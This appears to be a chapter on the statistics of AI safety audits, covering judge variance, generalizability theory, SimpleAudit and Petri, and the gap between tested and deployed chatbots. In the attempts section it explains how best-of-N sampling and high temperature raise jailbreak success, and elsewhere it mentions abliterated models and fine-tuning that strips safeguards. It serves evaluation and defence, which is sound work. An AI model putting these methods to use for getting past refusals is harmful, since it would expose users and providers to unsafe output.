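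A fair summary of the ASSERT audit is that Grok 4.3 complied less often than GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 under two judges, but the third judge's results showed no clear difference among the three. The order of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 depends on the judge, so a buyer could choose between them on price.

If the order of the top two matters, people could read the transcripts on which the GPT-5.5 and Opus judges disagree. There are about 70, of which 26 are from GPT-5.5 and between 39 and 47 are from Opus 4.7. The Opus 4.7 transcripts matter most, because the Opus judge flagged four of them and the GPT-5.5 judge flagged 43. Opus 4.7 would probably rank below GPT-5.5 if people upheld most of those 43 flags, and above it if they rejected most of them.

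## Measuring which part of the audit moves the result most

A specification curve shows how far a result moves across the combinations an auditor tried, but not how much each choice contributes or whether two more judges would help more than another hundred conversations. Exam boards face a similar problem, because a mark depends on the pupil, the questions and the examiner. Generalizability theory addresses it by splitting the variation in scores into a part for each source. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out the theory in a 1972 book, *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*, and recent studies of AI evaluation mostly cite Robert Brennan's textbook *Generalizability Theory* (2001).

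### A score as a sum of effects

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, applies the theory to models that answer test items and raters who score the answers. In the terms used here, each score is a sum:

score = overall average + system + item + judge + (system × item) + (system × judge) + (item × judge) + remainder.

The system effect is how much better or worse one chatbot is than the average chatbot, which is what the insurer wants to know. The item effect is the difficulty of a brief, and the judge effect is the judge's general leniency. The terms in brackets are interactions. A chatbot that does unusually badly on baggage questions has a system-by-item effect, and a judge that is unusually lenient towards one chatbot produces a system-by-judge effect. The remainder includes rerun noise. If the effects are independent, the total variance of a score is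 the sum of their variances, which are called variance components.

To estimate the components, the auditor needs a crossed design, in which every judge scores every system on every item. If a claims handler scored one chatbot and a language model scored the other, the auditor couldn't tell whether a higher score came from a better chatbot or a more lenient judge. She also needs some repeated scores to separate rerun noise from the three-way interaction of system, item and judge.

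In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) used a crossed design on MT-Bench, a general test of conversation. Five language models each answered 80 questions ten times, and the same five models scored every response from 1 to 10. The smallest model, Qwen 2.5 7B, received an average score of 7.13 from the five judges. The scores Qwen gave as a judge averaged 0.26 points below the panel's, so the system and judge effects alone predict an average of 6.87 for its scores of its own responses. The actual average was 8.02, and the difference of 1.15 is the system-by-judge effect for Qwen judging itself.

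The variance components are the averages of these squared effects, corrected for the small sample. The published averages for the 25 pairs imply a variance of about 0.44 for systems, 0.34 for judges and 0.33 for the interaction. The interaction variance is therefore nearly as large as the variance from judges' general differences in leniency.

### What cancels when two systems share a judge

Suppose judge *j* scores chatbots A and B on the same briefs. Leaving out the item terms and the remainder,

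A's score = average + A + *j* + (A × *j*)

B's score = average + B + *j* + (B × *j*)

difference = (A − B) + (A × *j*) − (B × *j*).

The judge's leniency, *j*, the difficulty of the briefs and the judge's leniency on particular briefs affect both chatbots equally, so they cancel in the difference between their scores. The system-by-judge terms don't cancel and, if they are independent with variance *V*, they add 2*V* to the variance of the difference under one judge, or 2*V*/*J* under the average of *J* judges.

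If the interaction variance is 9 squared percentage points, using one judge adds a variance of 18 to the difference between the chatbots, which is a standard deviation of 4.2 points. With four judges, the standard deviation is 2.1 points. A six-point gap would be inside the 95% margin from the choice of a single judge (about 8.3 points), but outside the margin for four (about 4.2). More briefs wouldn't shrink either margin, because each judge adds the same interaction to every brief.

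On MT-Bench, Zhu and colleagues estimate the judge variance separately for each system, so their figures combine judges' general leniency with their leniency toward particular systems. By this measure, judges account for more than 94% of the variance in a system's average score when one randomly chosen judge scores one response to each question. But the published averages imply that about 60% of the judge variance is leniency common to all five systems, which would cancel when comparing systems scored by the same judge. The other 40% can change the ranking, and more than half of that comes from scores given to Qwen.

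### One coefficient for rankings and another for rates

The generalizability coefficient is the share of the variation in average scores that reflects real differences between systems. For a ranking based on *I* items and *J* judges, with every judge scoring every response once, it is

V(system) / [V(system) + V(system × judge)/*J* + V(system × item)/*I* + V(remainder)/(*I* × *J*)].

It runs from 0 to 1, and 0.80 is a common benchmark. Once the auditor has estimated the components, she can enter other values of *I* and *J* to predict how reliable a different design would be.

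For an absolute rate, judge leniency and item difficulty no longer cancel, so the denominator must also include V(judge)/*J*, V(item)/*I* and V(item × judge)/(*I* × *J*). Many texts call the result the dependability coefficient, although Stanford AIMS Lab uses "generalizability coefficient" for a version that counts item difficulty as error.

The coefficient for rankings can be much higher than the one for absolute scores. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven language models, each from a different company, score 1,946 transcripts of company earnings calls on 13 measures, such as sentiment and political risk. Here the transcripts are the items to be ranked and the models are the judges. On average, differences between transcripts accounted for 34.4% of the variance, differences in the models' general level for 33.4%, and the remainder, including the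 model-by-transcript interaction, for 32.2%. These average shares give a coefficient of 0.52 for rankings and 0.34 for absolute scores with one model, and 0.88 and 0.79 with seven. When calculated separately for each measure, the coefficient for the seven-model average reached 0.80 on ten of the 13 measures for rankings but on only five for absolute scores.

The coefficient depends partly on how much the systems differ, so it can be high even when some pairs of systems are in the wrong order. The MT-Bench averages give 0.57 for one judge and 0.87 for five, ignoring uncertainty from the choice of questions. Most of the variation between systems comes from two weaker models, Llama and Qwen. For the other three, whose averages are within 0.14 points of one another, the same calculation gives zero, so the 0.87 would be of almost no use to an insurer choosing among them.

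### Safety ratings on AILuminate

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimated variance components for safety labels on AILuminate, the set of harmful requests that Latif and colleagues also used. The study took 36 requests, three from each of 12 hazard categories, and collected responses from four models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI. Dropping three refusals left 141 responses. A panel of three language models labelled each response as safe or unsafe under five wordings of the judge prompt and three temperature settings, with eight runs of each combination. The resulting 50,760 labels cost about $12.

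In the April 2026 version, the interaction between response and judge accounted for 43.9% of the variance in a single label, the largest share. The judges mostly agreed on the overall share of safe responses, and on most individual responses, but disagreed about which borderline responses were safe. Rerun noise and other unexplained variation made up about 28%, and differences between responses within a hazard category about 18%. The interaction's share stayed between 33% and 45% when Messing left out each judge in turn, so no single judge was responsible for it.

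A later revision instead gives shares of the variance in the *average* score. Judges' overall leniency accounts for 43.8%, the item-by-judge interaction for 16.7%, and all judge-related terms together for 73%. The similarity between 43.9% and 43.8% is a coincidence, since they describe different components. Averaging over many responses shrinks the item-by-judge term but not the leniency term. With 141 responses, a leniency variance about a fiftieth of the item-by-judge variance is enough to produce the revision's shares.

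These results are about the uncertainty in a safe rate, so the 73% share from judges may not apply to a ranking. A judge's leniency would cancel in a ranking, and Messing pools the four systems' responses without estimating the system-by-judge interaction. The shares also depend on the scale. About 94% of the labels were "safe", and when Messing analysed the log-odds of a label instead of its probability, the item-by-judge share rose from 44% to 87%. The order of the main components is therefore more informative than the exact percentages, and an auditor whose chatbot fails more often should estimate the shares from her own data.

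Prompt wording accounted for less than 5% of the variance in a label, which seems to conflict with Zhang's finding that rewording a judge's prompt could move a harmful rate by 20 points. Most of Zhang's variation came from copyright requests, so the mix of test cases probably explains some of the difference. Messing also treats the AILuminate estimate as a lower bound, because paraphrases written by a language model may be more alike than prompts written by different researchers.

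Messing used the components to predict the standard error of 360 possible designs, starting from one judge, one prompt and one run on all 141 responses. For the same money, designs with fewer responses and more judges had a 9% lower standard error. Using three judges and three prompts on every response cost nine times as much and lowered it by 49%. Using all five prompts, three judges and eight runs cost 120 times as much as the starting design but lowered the error by only another 3%.

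In the April projections, which leave out the judges' overall leniency, doubling the number of responses with three judges reduced the variance by 38.7%, and adding five runs reduced it by less than 0.1%. Going back to one judge more than doubled the variance. In the later revision, which includes leniency, averaging over several judges helps more than any other single change, and adding responses comes second.

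### Rotating the judges

A panel normally multiplies the cost of labelling by the number of judges, so Zhu and colleagues propose rotating the judges. The system produces several fresh responses to each question, and each response goes to the next judge in a repeating cycle that continues from one question to the next. If there is only one response per question, the auditor has to shuffle the questions first so that one judge doesn't get all the questions on a topic. Each judge scores an equal share of the responses, so the average score is as lenient as the full panel's.

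With *n* questions, *K* judges and *B* labels per question, the variance on top of the variation between questions is

- all judges on each response: [*K* × V(response) + V(remainder)] / (*n* × *B*)
- a random judge for each response: [V(response) + V(judge) + V(remainder)] / (*n* × *B*)
- rotation: [V(response) + V(remainder)] / (*n* × *B*).

V(response) is the variation between a system's responses to the same question. On MT-Bench, it ranged from about 0 to 0.27 depending on the system, while V(judge) ranged from 0.34 to 0.95 and V(remainder) from 0.56 to 1.49. With five labels per question, rotation's variance was 27% to 40% lower than that of random assignment at the same cost.

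Zhu and colleagues also simulated 5,000 audits with each method and counted how often the top system differed from the full panel's choice. With five labels per question, this happened in 51% of audits with a single judge, 33% with random judges, 27% with all five judges on each response and 20% with rotation. With 50 labels per question, the rate fell to 0.2% with rotation but stayed at about 50% with a single judge.

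Much of the benefit comes from simply using more than one judge. For Qwen, choosing one judge for the whole audit adds a variance of 0.95 to the average score. Spreading 400 labels randomly across the panel reduces that to about 0.002, and rotation removes the rest. On MindEval, a test of mental health support, all three multi-judge methods always identified the panel's top system with five labels per question, so rotation made no practical difference there.

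The claimed saving counts only judge calls. In the insurer's audit, a six-turn conversation with a probing model probably costs more than a label. If the auditor already has her transcripts, having every judge label each one is more precise than having a single judge label each. Rotation also leaves her with one label per transcript, so she can't see which transcripts the judges disagree on. She could have all the judges label a pilot sample, read the disputed transcripts and settle the rubric, and then rotate the judges over the rest.

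### Dividing a budget among conversations, judges and reruns

Suppose the insurer's two chatbots have harmful rates near 20%, and the interaction variance is again 9. A single yes-or-no label at that rate has a variance of 1,600 squared points (0.2 × 0.8 × 100²). Suppose 1,200 of this comes from the conversation and 400 from how a particular judge labels it. With *n* conversations per chatbot, *J* judges and *L* labels per chatbot, the variance of the gap is 2 × (9/*J* + 1,200/*n* + 400/*L*), assuming the conversations are independent.

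| Conversations per chatbot | Judges | Labels per chatbot | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | One | 100 | 7.1 points |
| 100 | Four, each on every transcript | 400 | 5.5 points |
| 400 | One | 400 | 5.1 points |
| 400 | Four, in rotation | 400 | 3.5 points |
| 400 | Four, each on every transcript | 1,600 | 3.3 points |
| 10,000 | One | 10,000 | 4.3 points |

The main source of error is the small sample when an audit uses 100 conversations, and the reliance on a single judge when it uses 400. Rotating four judges across the 400 conversations reduces the error by almost a third without any extra labels. Using one judge for 10,000 conversations still gives a larger error than using four for 400.

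Rerunning the same judge reduces only the random part of the last term, but it matters more when a decision depends on a single transcript. In *The Coin Flip Judge*, Yagubyan (2026) asked each of two small OpenAI models 50 times which of two similarly good answers was better, for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from that judge's majority verdict. A majority vote needed 11 runs to match the 50-run verdict 95% of the time. But the two judges agreed on only 76% of the tasks, and more reruns would not resolve their disagreements on the rest.

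An auditor can also mislead herself by using her whole budget to add test items. Messing ran simulated audits using 4,676 comparisons of chatbot answers. With 2,000 comparisons but only one judge and one prompt, the usual 95% interval contained the average over all three judges and five prompts just 78% of the time. That was less often than with 100 comparisons, because the extra comparisons narrowed the interval around the result from that one judge and prompt.

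All these calculations depend on components that the auditor must first estimate. Messing recommends a pilot with at least 30 items, three prompt wordings and five runs, or about 450 calls for one judge. Reusing components estimated for another judge is risky. In simulations that applied components from a steadier model to a noisier one and vice versa, the predicted variance was off by 55% to 154%, although the pilot still identified the most useful change in about nine cases out of ten.

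### Whether the judges are a sample

Dividing an interaction variance by four assumes the four judges are like random draws from a larger population. Researchers disagree about whether that is reasonable. Boustanifar and Mansouri treat their models as draws from a population of possible providers when they assess absolute scores, and Messing's revision includes the variation expected from new judges. Zhu and colleagues treat their five judges as the whole population, so the judge variance falls to zero when all five take part. Messing's April version also treats judges as specific choices, and Fogliato and colleagues declined to estimate variance components for a similar reason.

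The standard error can depend more on which judges the result is meant to cover than on anything else in the calculation. With all five judges and all ten responses per question, the standard error of Qwen's average on MT-Bench is about 0.14 points if the result covers only those five judges, and about 0.5 points if it covers judges in general.

Auditors can justify treating judges as a sample because a buyer wants to know whether the finding would hold under other judges. Companies retire models, and the next auditor will use different ones. But auditors pick well-known models they can afford from a handful of companies, rather than drawing at random from a list of "defensible judges", and no such list exists. The models may also make the same mistakes, as Schwinn and colleagues found with safety classifiers, in which case four judges provide less information than four independent ones would.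 A new kind of judge, such as a claims handler, could give results well outside the range that four language models suggest.

Small panels make the problem worse, because the number of judges limits how well the auditor can estimate how much judges vary. If leniency follows a bell curve and the auditor has many transcripts, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation of leniency across judges runs from about 0.5 to 6.3 times the estimate with three judges, 0.6 to 2.9 times with five, and 0.7 to 1.8 times with ten. Adding more transcripts doesn't narrow these intervals. One unusual judge can dominate the estimate, and a panel that happens to agree can make the variance look like zero.

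The ASSERT audit used three systems and three judges. Its compliance rates imply a system-by-judge variance of about 128 squared points, which would give the gap between two systems a standard deviation of 16 points under one judge. The 95% interval for that standard deviation is about 10 to 46 points. The interaction is clearly large, but with so small a panel the estimate is too imprecise to predict a fourth judge's results or to work out how many judges the next audit needs.

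An auditor who can't defend the sampling assumption can still report results for the judges she used. She can name the panel and give its average, with a margin for variation across conversations and reruns. She can also give each judge's result and check whether the conclusion changes when she leaves one out. None of this requires the judges to be a sample from a larger population. However, she can't give a trustworthy 95% interval for a judge nobody has tried. If the insurer has a particular new judge in mind, she can run it on the stored transcripts to measure its result directly.

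## Changing how the behaviour is elicited

A new judge can only relabel what the chatbot has already written. Suppose the insurer's chatbot resists a customer's first seven challenges and gives the false assurance after the eighth. If the auditor stopped every conversation after six turns, the assurance isn't in her transcripts, and she has to run new, longer conversations to find it.

Before changing anything, the auditor should read her transcripts and count how many tested the chatbot, for instance by having the customer ask about something the policy excludes. If only 60 of the 100 did, and all 20 harmful transcripts are among them, the chatbot failed in a third of the conversations that tested it.

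### Changing one part at a time

The auditor can vary the probing model, the test cases, the number of turns and the number of attempts. She should change one of these at a time, keep the chatbot, judge and rubric fixed, and rerun the original version alongside the changed one to measure how much results vary between identical runs.

A researcher can change the probing model by giving the same briefs and instructions to another company's model. In the ASSERT audit, this change alone raised GPT-5.5's compliance rate from 82% to above 90%. The two sets of conversations diverge after the first message, so the researcher should compare results brief by brief. She should also check that the new model stays in character, because a model playing a customer can make an unsafe chatbot look safe if it stops after one polite question.

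To change the test cases, she can ask someone else to write briefs to the same specification, or translate the existing ones. The effect can be large. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) scored two families of open models from 0 to 100, with higher scores for safer behaviour. On four Norwegian sets of scenarios, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 averaged 38 and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 averaged 23. On three English sets, Gemma averaged 24 and Qwen 68. The sets covered partly different topics, but the models' order also reversed on health alone and on safety alone. The judge was a Qwen model, but a constant preference for Qwen wouldn't explain why Gemma led in Norwegian.

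To test the effect of the number of turns, she can hold one ten-turn conversation per brief and have the judge label it as it stood after one, three, six and ten turns. This works only if the probing model doesn't pace itself to a known turn limit. Many benchmarks use separate cases for short and long conversations, which makes the effect of length harder to isolate. In *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026), model rankings on single requests and on continuing conversations had a Spearman correlation of 0.73. GLM-4-32B rose from sixth to first and DeepSeek-V2-Lite fell from third to eighth. But the benchmark organises its single requests by type of risk and its conversations by mechanism, so the cases probably changed along with the length.

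Longer conversations affect some models more than others. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) compared 14 models' first responses with their behaviour over conversations in which the user clarified the request. Safety fell least in Claude models and more in Qwen-3 and OLMo-3 models.

### How attempts add up

If each attempt independently has a probability *p* of producing a harmful response, the probability of at least one in *K* attempts is

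1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

With *p* at 1% and 50 attempts, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. The auditor could therefore publish 1% or 39% for the same chatbot, depending on how many attempts she makes. False alarms also add up over attempts, as they did over the rubric's ten criteria. A judge that wrongly flags one in 200 harmless responses would flag at least one in a set of 50 about 22% of the time.

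The formula gives the rate for a whole set of test cases only if every case has the same *p*, which is rarely true. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, let each prompt have its own chance of success, drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. Three ways of spreading the same 1% average across the insurer's briefs give very different results:

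| Spread of the risk | 1 attempt | 50 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every brief fails 1% of the time | 1% | 39% | over 99.9% |
| Risk varies (beta distribution with α = 0.1, β = 9.9) | 1% | 17% | 37% |
| One brief in 100 always fails, the others never do | 1% | 1% | 1% |

A ranking can therefore depend on the number of attempts. If one chatbot always fails on 4% of briefs and never on the rest, and another fails 1% of the time on every brief, the first looks four times worse after one attempt, but the second looks worse from five attempts on. Feng and colleagues found such a reversal between two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. An attack that randomly alters the text of a request was less successful than the other on the first attempt, but more successful by the fifteenth.

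An auditor who can't afford 1,000 attempts per prompt can extrapolate from a smaller number. In the beta model, the share of prompts that have not yet produced a harmful response shrinks roughly in proportion to *N*^−α, where *N* is the number of attempts, so

success at *N* ≈ 1 − (1 − success at *n*) × (*n*/*N*)^α.

If 60% of prompts have succeeded after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the prediction for 1,000 is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.4, or 84%. Feng and colleagues predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts from results at 100 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points (1.25 in their introduction), compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. The estimate of α applies only to the prompts, attack, target system and judge that produced it. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) discusses a similar pattern in two earlier studies, one on mathematics problems and one on attacks.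 In both, the negative logarithm of the average success rate fell as a power of the number of attempts.

All these formulas assume that repeated attempts on the same prompt are independent. If the software returns a stored copy of the first response, 50 attempts amount to one. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), a study of benchmarks scored by language models, 99.8% of the repeated judge calls at first returned an identical cached response. Attempts within one conversation also affect each other, since an early refusal may make later ones more likely. A human attacker who learns from each failure could do better than the formula predicts, and one whose account the provider blocks after ten attempts would do worse. The auditor can test the prediction by making all 50 attempts on some of her briefs.

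### When attack success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that researchers often compare attack success rates that don't measure the same thing. They say that for a comparison to be meaningful, the rates must estimate quantities that make sense to compare, and must be valid measurements of those quantities. A medical trial that compared three-year survival on one treatment with two-year survival on another would fail the first condition, however many patients it had.

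The comparison described earlier, between the best of 392 responses and a single response, fails in the same way. The original researchers had credited their attack's success to particular sampling settings, such as a higher temperature. Chouldechova and colleagues tested this on two Llama 2 models by drawing 49 responses to each of 100 harmful prompts under each of 49 settings. The settings helped mainly because the attack had many tries. The success rate for a single response stayed at about 20% under nearly all settings, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 rose with temperature, because higher temperatures gave more prompts a small chance of success instead of almost none.

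Repeating a harmful request many times can get a model to comply even without an attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified prompts to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0, and 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once. An earlier study had tested 17 attacks on the same model with about 50 tries each. Its best attack reached 88%, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so we can't tell from the five-point gap whether the best attack beats simple repetition. Some of the 160 prompts were not actually harmful, which inflates both figures. Even so, anyone who claims that a new attack works should show that it beats sending the plain request the same number of times.

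Papers also use the same name for different calculations. "Top-1" can mean the share of prompts on which at least one attack template succeeds, or the success rate of the single best template. If two templates each work on a different half of the prompts, the first calculation gives 100% and the second 50%. The result also depends on whether the researchers tuned the attack on the test prompts.

Success rates for different kinds of harm are also hard to compare, because nobody has matched the difficulty of the prompts. If a model has a higher success rate for "adult content" than for "hate", the adult-content prompts may just have been easier. The comparison would make sense if both sets of prompts came from real use.

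Rates that estimate comparable quantities can still be wrong if some prompts are harmless or the judge's errors differ between systems. Chouldechova and colleagues point to published results in which an attack's success rate, as scored by a rule-based judge, was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a ChatGPT judge, the rates were 64% and 36%, which reversed the order.

None of this undermines tests that only aim to show that a behaviour exists. An auditor who reports a rate should also report the number of attempts, how she chose which response to score, and how she combined the labels. If she also keeps the label of every attempt, others can recalculate the rate for fewer attempts.

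### SimpleAudit's three checks

Gautam and colleagues studied what to do when no labelled benchmark exists to check an audit against. Their example is a Norwegian public agency choosing a language model to run on its own computers. They tested Simula's *SimpleAudit*, an open-source tool in which a probing model, called the auditor, questions a target system over several turns. A judge rates each conversation from 0, a critical failure, to 4, a pass. The score is the average rating rescaled to 0 to 100, and the critical rate is the share of conversations rated 0.

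Four sizes of Qwen3.5, with 4, 9, 35 and 122 billion parameters, served as probing models and judges. The three smaller ones were also target systems, each in its normal form and in an "abliterated" version, modified to remove its tendency to refuse. Each combination ran ten times on eight Norwegian scenarios, with a probing model and judge at least as large as the target.

A working instrument should give normal models higher scores than their abliterated versions, which have had their refusals removed. AUROC here is the probability that a random run of the normal model scores higher than a random run of the abliterated one, so 0.5 is chance. It ranged from 0.89 to 1.00 when the judge and probing model were the two largest Qwen models. This is an easy test, because an abliterated model differs far more from the original than two competing chatbots usually differ from each other. The test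 also covers only harm that refusals prevent, so it may provide little evidence about false assurance.

**Variation driven by the target.** Scores should depend more on the target system than on who questions or judges it. Gautam and colleagues measured this with partial eta squared:

partial share = factor's sum of squares / (factor's sum of squares + unexplained sum of squares).

The target's share was 0.52 (95% interval 0.41 to 0.62), the probing model's 0.28 (0.21 to 0.39) and the judge's 0.25 (0.18 to 0.34). These add up to 1.05 because each share's denominator includes only that factor and the unexplained variation. If the factors don't overlap, the published shares imply that the target accounts for roughly 38% of the total variation, the probing model 14% and the judge 12%, with 36% unexplained.

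The difference matters more when the analysis covers only the normal models. The partial shares are then 0.86, 0.73 and 0.69, which add up to 2.28. The probing model's ordinary share rises only from about 14% to 23%. Its partial share jumps enough to make it seem far more important than before, but most of that jump comes from a drop in unexplained variation.

**Stability over reruns.** For normal models, a single run's score typically differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points, and a nine-run average differed by only 0.9. Gautam and colleagues conclude that ten runs are enough for scores to settle within about a point, but the nine-run average contains nine of the ten runs it is compared with. If no run appears twice, its distance from the ten-run average is always one-ninth of the left-out run's distance, and 8.3 divided by 9 is about 0.9. The same improvement would appear with any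 instrument. The 8.3 points suggest that an average of ten fresh runs would typically miss a scenario's long-run score by about three points, although an average over many scenarios would be steadier.

### Weak judges and overly strong probing models

To choose a judge, Gautam and colleagues compared each Qwen model's ratings with those of GPT-5. They counted how often a judge gave one of the two mildest ratings to a conversation that GPT-5 had given one of the two most severe. The 4-billion-parameter judge did so 44% of the time, the two largest Qwen judges about 10%, and GPT-5, when compared with its own earlier ratings, 4%. The researchers also rejected the 9-billion-parameter judge, but don't give its rate in the text. These figures measure agreement with GPT-5, which may be wrong, so they don't replace human labels.

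A weak probing model may not press hard enough to reveal a failure, but GPT-5 pressed so hard that the normal models' scores fell into a narrow band near the bottom of the scale, leaving little difference between them. A smaller increase in the probing model's strength also made the smallest target somewhat harder to distinguish from its abliterated version. With the 35-billion-parameter judge, replacing the 35-billion probing model with the 122-billion one reduced the AUROC for that target from 0.97 to 0.89, because the stronger model pushed the normal target's scores down towards the abliterated version's already low scores.

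Gautam and colleagues therefore recommend a probing model whose capability suits the systems under test, and Simula advises users not to pick the strongest available model by default. This is sensible for detecting differences between systems, but it can't be the only criterion. If determined attackers will use the insurer's chatbot and every candidate fails against them, then finding no difference is correct. The auditor should decide which users the probing model represents before checking whether scores bunch at either end of the scale.

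### Petri under the same checks

Petri is an open-source tool from Anthropic for finding unexpected behaviour. Its probing model can send messages and use tools, and its judge scores each conversation on 38 default dimensions for people to review. Gautam and colleagues ran it on the same scenarios and local models, with ten reruns, to see whether the scores on any dimension could be used for comparisons.

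The "concerning" dimension passed all three checks. It separated normal from abliterated models with an AUROC of at least 0.99 in all 12 combinations of target size, judge and probing model. The evidence on variation is less clear, because the target's partial share was only 0.20 when the analysis included both versions of the models. That is surprisingly low given how well the scores separated the two versions, and it may be because the analysis grouped targets by size alone.

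Other dimensions failed, which shows that the checks can reject a bad score. Scores for "unprompted bizarre behaviour" depended mostly on the target system, but their AUROC was 0.83, 0.39 and 0.54 for the three target sizes. They probably reflected a model's size instead of its safety. The judge accounted for at least as much of the variation in "admirable" scores as the target did.

Only 14 of Petri's 38 dimensions responded clearly to safety or model size, and 13 never registered anything in these scenarios. Someone who wants a single score from Petri must choose the dimensions before seeing the results, or risk picking those that favour a preferred model. Petri also used about 1.7 times as many tokens per run as SimpleAudit. Gautam and colleagues don't treat the comparison as a contest, since Petri's broader set of dimensions suits its purpose of discovery.

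### Borealis and Gemma in Norwegian

Gautam and colleagues then compared Borealis, a Norwegian model, with Google's Gemma 3 at four sizes. They used 36 Norwegian scenarios, five turns and ten reruns, with the largest Qwen model as both probing model and judge. Each cell below gives Borealis's score minus Gemma's, then the same difference for critical rates, both in percentage points. Borealis does better when the first number is positive and the second is negative.

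| Category | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | +0.8 / −2.5 | +14.2 / −23.9 | +7.0 / −4.7 | +6.0 / −7.5 |
| Healthcare | +2.5 / −7.0 | +24.0 / −30.0 | +9.5 / −5.0 | +8.2 / −9.0 |
| Language | −1.2 / +3.8 | +4.1 / −7.5 | −0.9 / +2.5 | +1.6 / +3.8 |
| Public sector | −0.2 / +1.0 | +15.2 / −27.0 | +10.2 / −7.0 | +8.2 / −12.0 |
| Safety | +1.9 / −7.5 | +10.6 / −28.8 | +7.8 / −8.8 | +5.0 / −11.2 |

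Borealis leads overall at every size on both measures. Allowing only for variation between reruns, the 95% margins of error on its score lead are about 1, 2, 4 and 4 points from the smallest size to the largest, so only the 1B lead could easily be due to chance. Using a different set of scenarios would add uncertainty.

The category matters because Gemma does slightly better on language at 1B and 12B. The choice of measure matters only for language at 27B, where Borealis has the higher average score but more critical failures. The measures can disagree because good conversations can offset terrible ones in an average. A chatbot with 95 passes and five critical failures scores 95, while one with 100 minor faults and no critical failures scores 75. An agency that worries most about rare disasters could reasonably choose the second chatbot.

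But the evidence for a real conflict between Borealis and Gemma is weak. The published percentages imply eight language scenarios run ten times each, so the 3.8-point difference in critical rates is three conversations out of 80. An agency that mostly needs help with language should run more language scenarios before choosing Gemma.

It should also look at the absolute results. The largest Borealis model scored only 43.7 out of 100 and had a critical failure in 15.3% of conversations, compared with 22.8% for the largest Gemma. Gautam and colleagues present the figures for experts to review and don't recommend using either model.

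### Why studies disagree about the main source of variation

Gautam and colleagues argue that the probing model matters more than the judge when comparing systems, because much of the judges' disagreement cancels in the differences. Other studies found that judges were the largest source of variation. The studies varied different things and compared different quantities:

| Study | What varied | What the judge scored | Quantity analysed |
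|---|---|---|---|
| Messing | Judges, prompts, temperature | Stored responses from four systems, pooled | One overall safe rate |
| Zhu and colleagues | Questions, responses, judges | Responses to fixed questions | Each system's average |
| Anand | Systems, questions, judges | Responses to fixed questions | Differences between systems |
| Gautam and colleagues | Systems, probing models, judges | Whole conversations | Scores, then differences between systems |

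Only Gautam et al. used a probing model, so the other three studies couldn't have found that it mattered. Messing and Zhu et al. also analysed rates and averages, in which a judge's general leniency doesn't cancel out. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared models across four benchmarks and four kinds of surrounding software, and found that the largest component was the interaction between model and benchmark, rather than the judge or the probing model.

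The evidence that probing models matter more than judges is weaker than the shares suggest. With local models only, the intervals for the two shares overlap heavily. Adding GPT-5 moved the shares apart, to 0.39 for the probing model and 0.18 for the judge, but these shares describe absolute scores. A probing model that lowered every system's score by ten points would have a large share without changing any comparison. The analysis has no term for the interaction between target and probing model, so it can't show an effect on comparisons. The better evidence is that the gaps between normal models collapsed when GPT-5 was the probing model.

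The judges in this study may also have agreed more than usual about which system was better, because all of them except GPT-5 were sizes of Qwen3.5, as were all the target systems in the checks. In the ASSERT audit, judges from different companies ranked two systems in opposite orders. Anand also found that judges disagreed about particular systems. On MT-Bench questions, the reliability of one judge's ranking could not exceed 0.60 with a panel of nine judges, or 0.80 with only the six current ones, however many questions were used.

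The insurer's auditor can find out which matters more in her own audit by testing both chatbots with two probing models and having two judges label every transcript. Suppose the gap between the chatbots' harmful rates comes out like this:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Mild customer | 15 points | 14 points |
| Persistent customer | 3 points | 4 points |

The gap shifts by 10 to 12 points when the customer changes, but by only one when the judge does. With 400 conversations per chatbot for each type of customer and harmful rates near 20%, the shift between customers has a margin of error of about eight points, so it is probably real. If so, hiring more judges would add little. She would learn more by checking the insurer's chat logs to see how persistent its customers are.

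## Moving from the tested configuration to the deployed one

So far the insurer's chatbot has stayed the same while the auditor changed how she tested it. But customers may use a different version from the one she tested. Suppose she tested the supplier's standard version, and the insurer has since added its own instructions, connected the chatbot to its policy documents and launched it in Spanish. She then has to find out whether her 20% harmful rate applies to the version customers use.

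### Listing the differences

The auditor asks the insurer's engineers for the settings in use and compares them with her own records.

| Part | In the audit | In service | How it could affect false assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Supplier's default | Asks for short, friendly answers | Short answers may omit conditions |
| Tools | None | Search of policy documents | The chatbot may quote the right clause, or last year's |
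| Scaffold | One model call | Splits long questions, then combines the answers | Details may get lost on the way |
| Filter | Off | Blocks some medical answers | May remove a false assurance, or a warning |
| Fine-tuning | None | Trained on call-centre transcripts | May copy the staff's reassuring tone |
| Language | English | English and Spanish | Safety may differ between the two |
| Definition of harm | Auditor's | Local regulator's | The same answer may get a different label |

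All of these are plausible. Gautam and colleagues found that the two model families they scored ranked in opposite orders in Norwegian and English. Fine-tuning can also undo protections that a developer built in. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, studied open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered the training data for safety. It judged that the filtering was effective but might not withstand fine-tuning.

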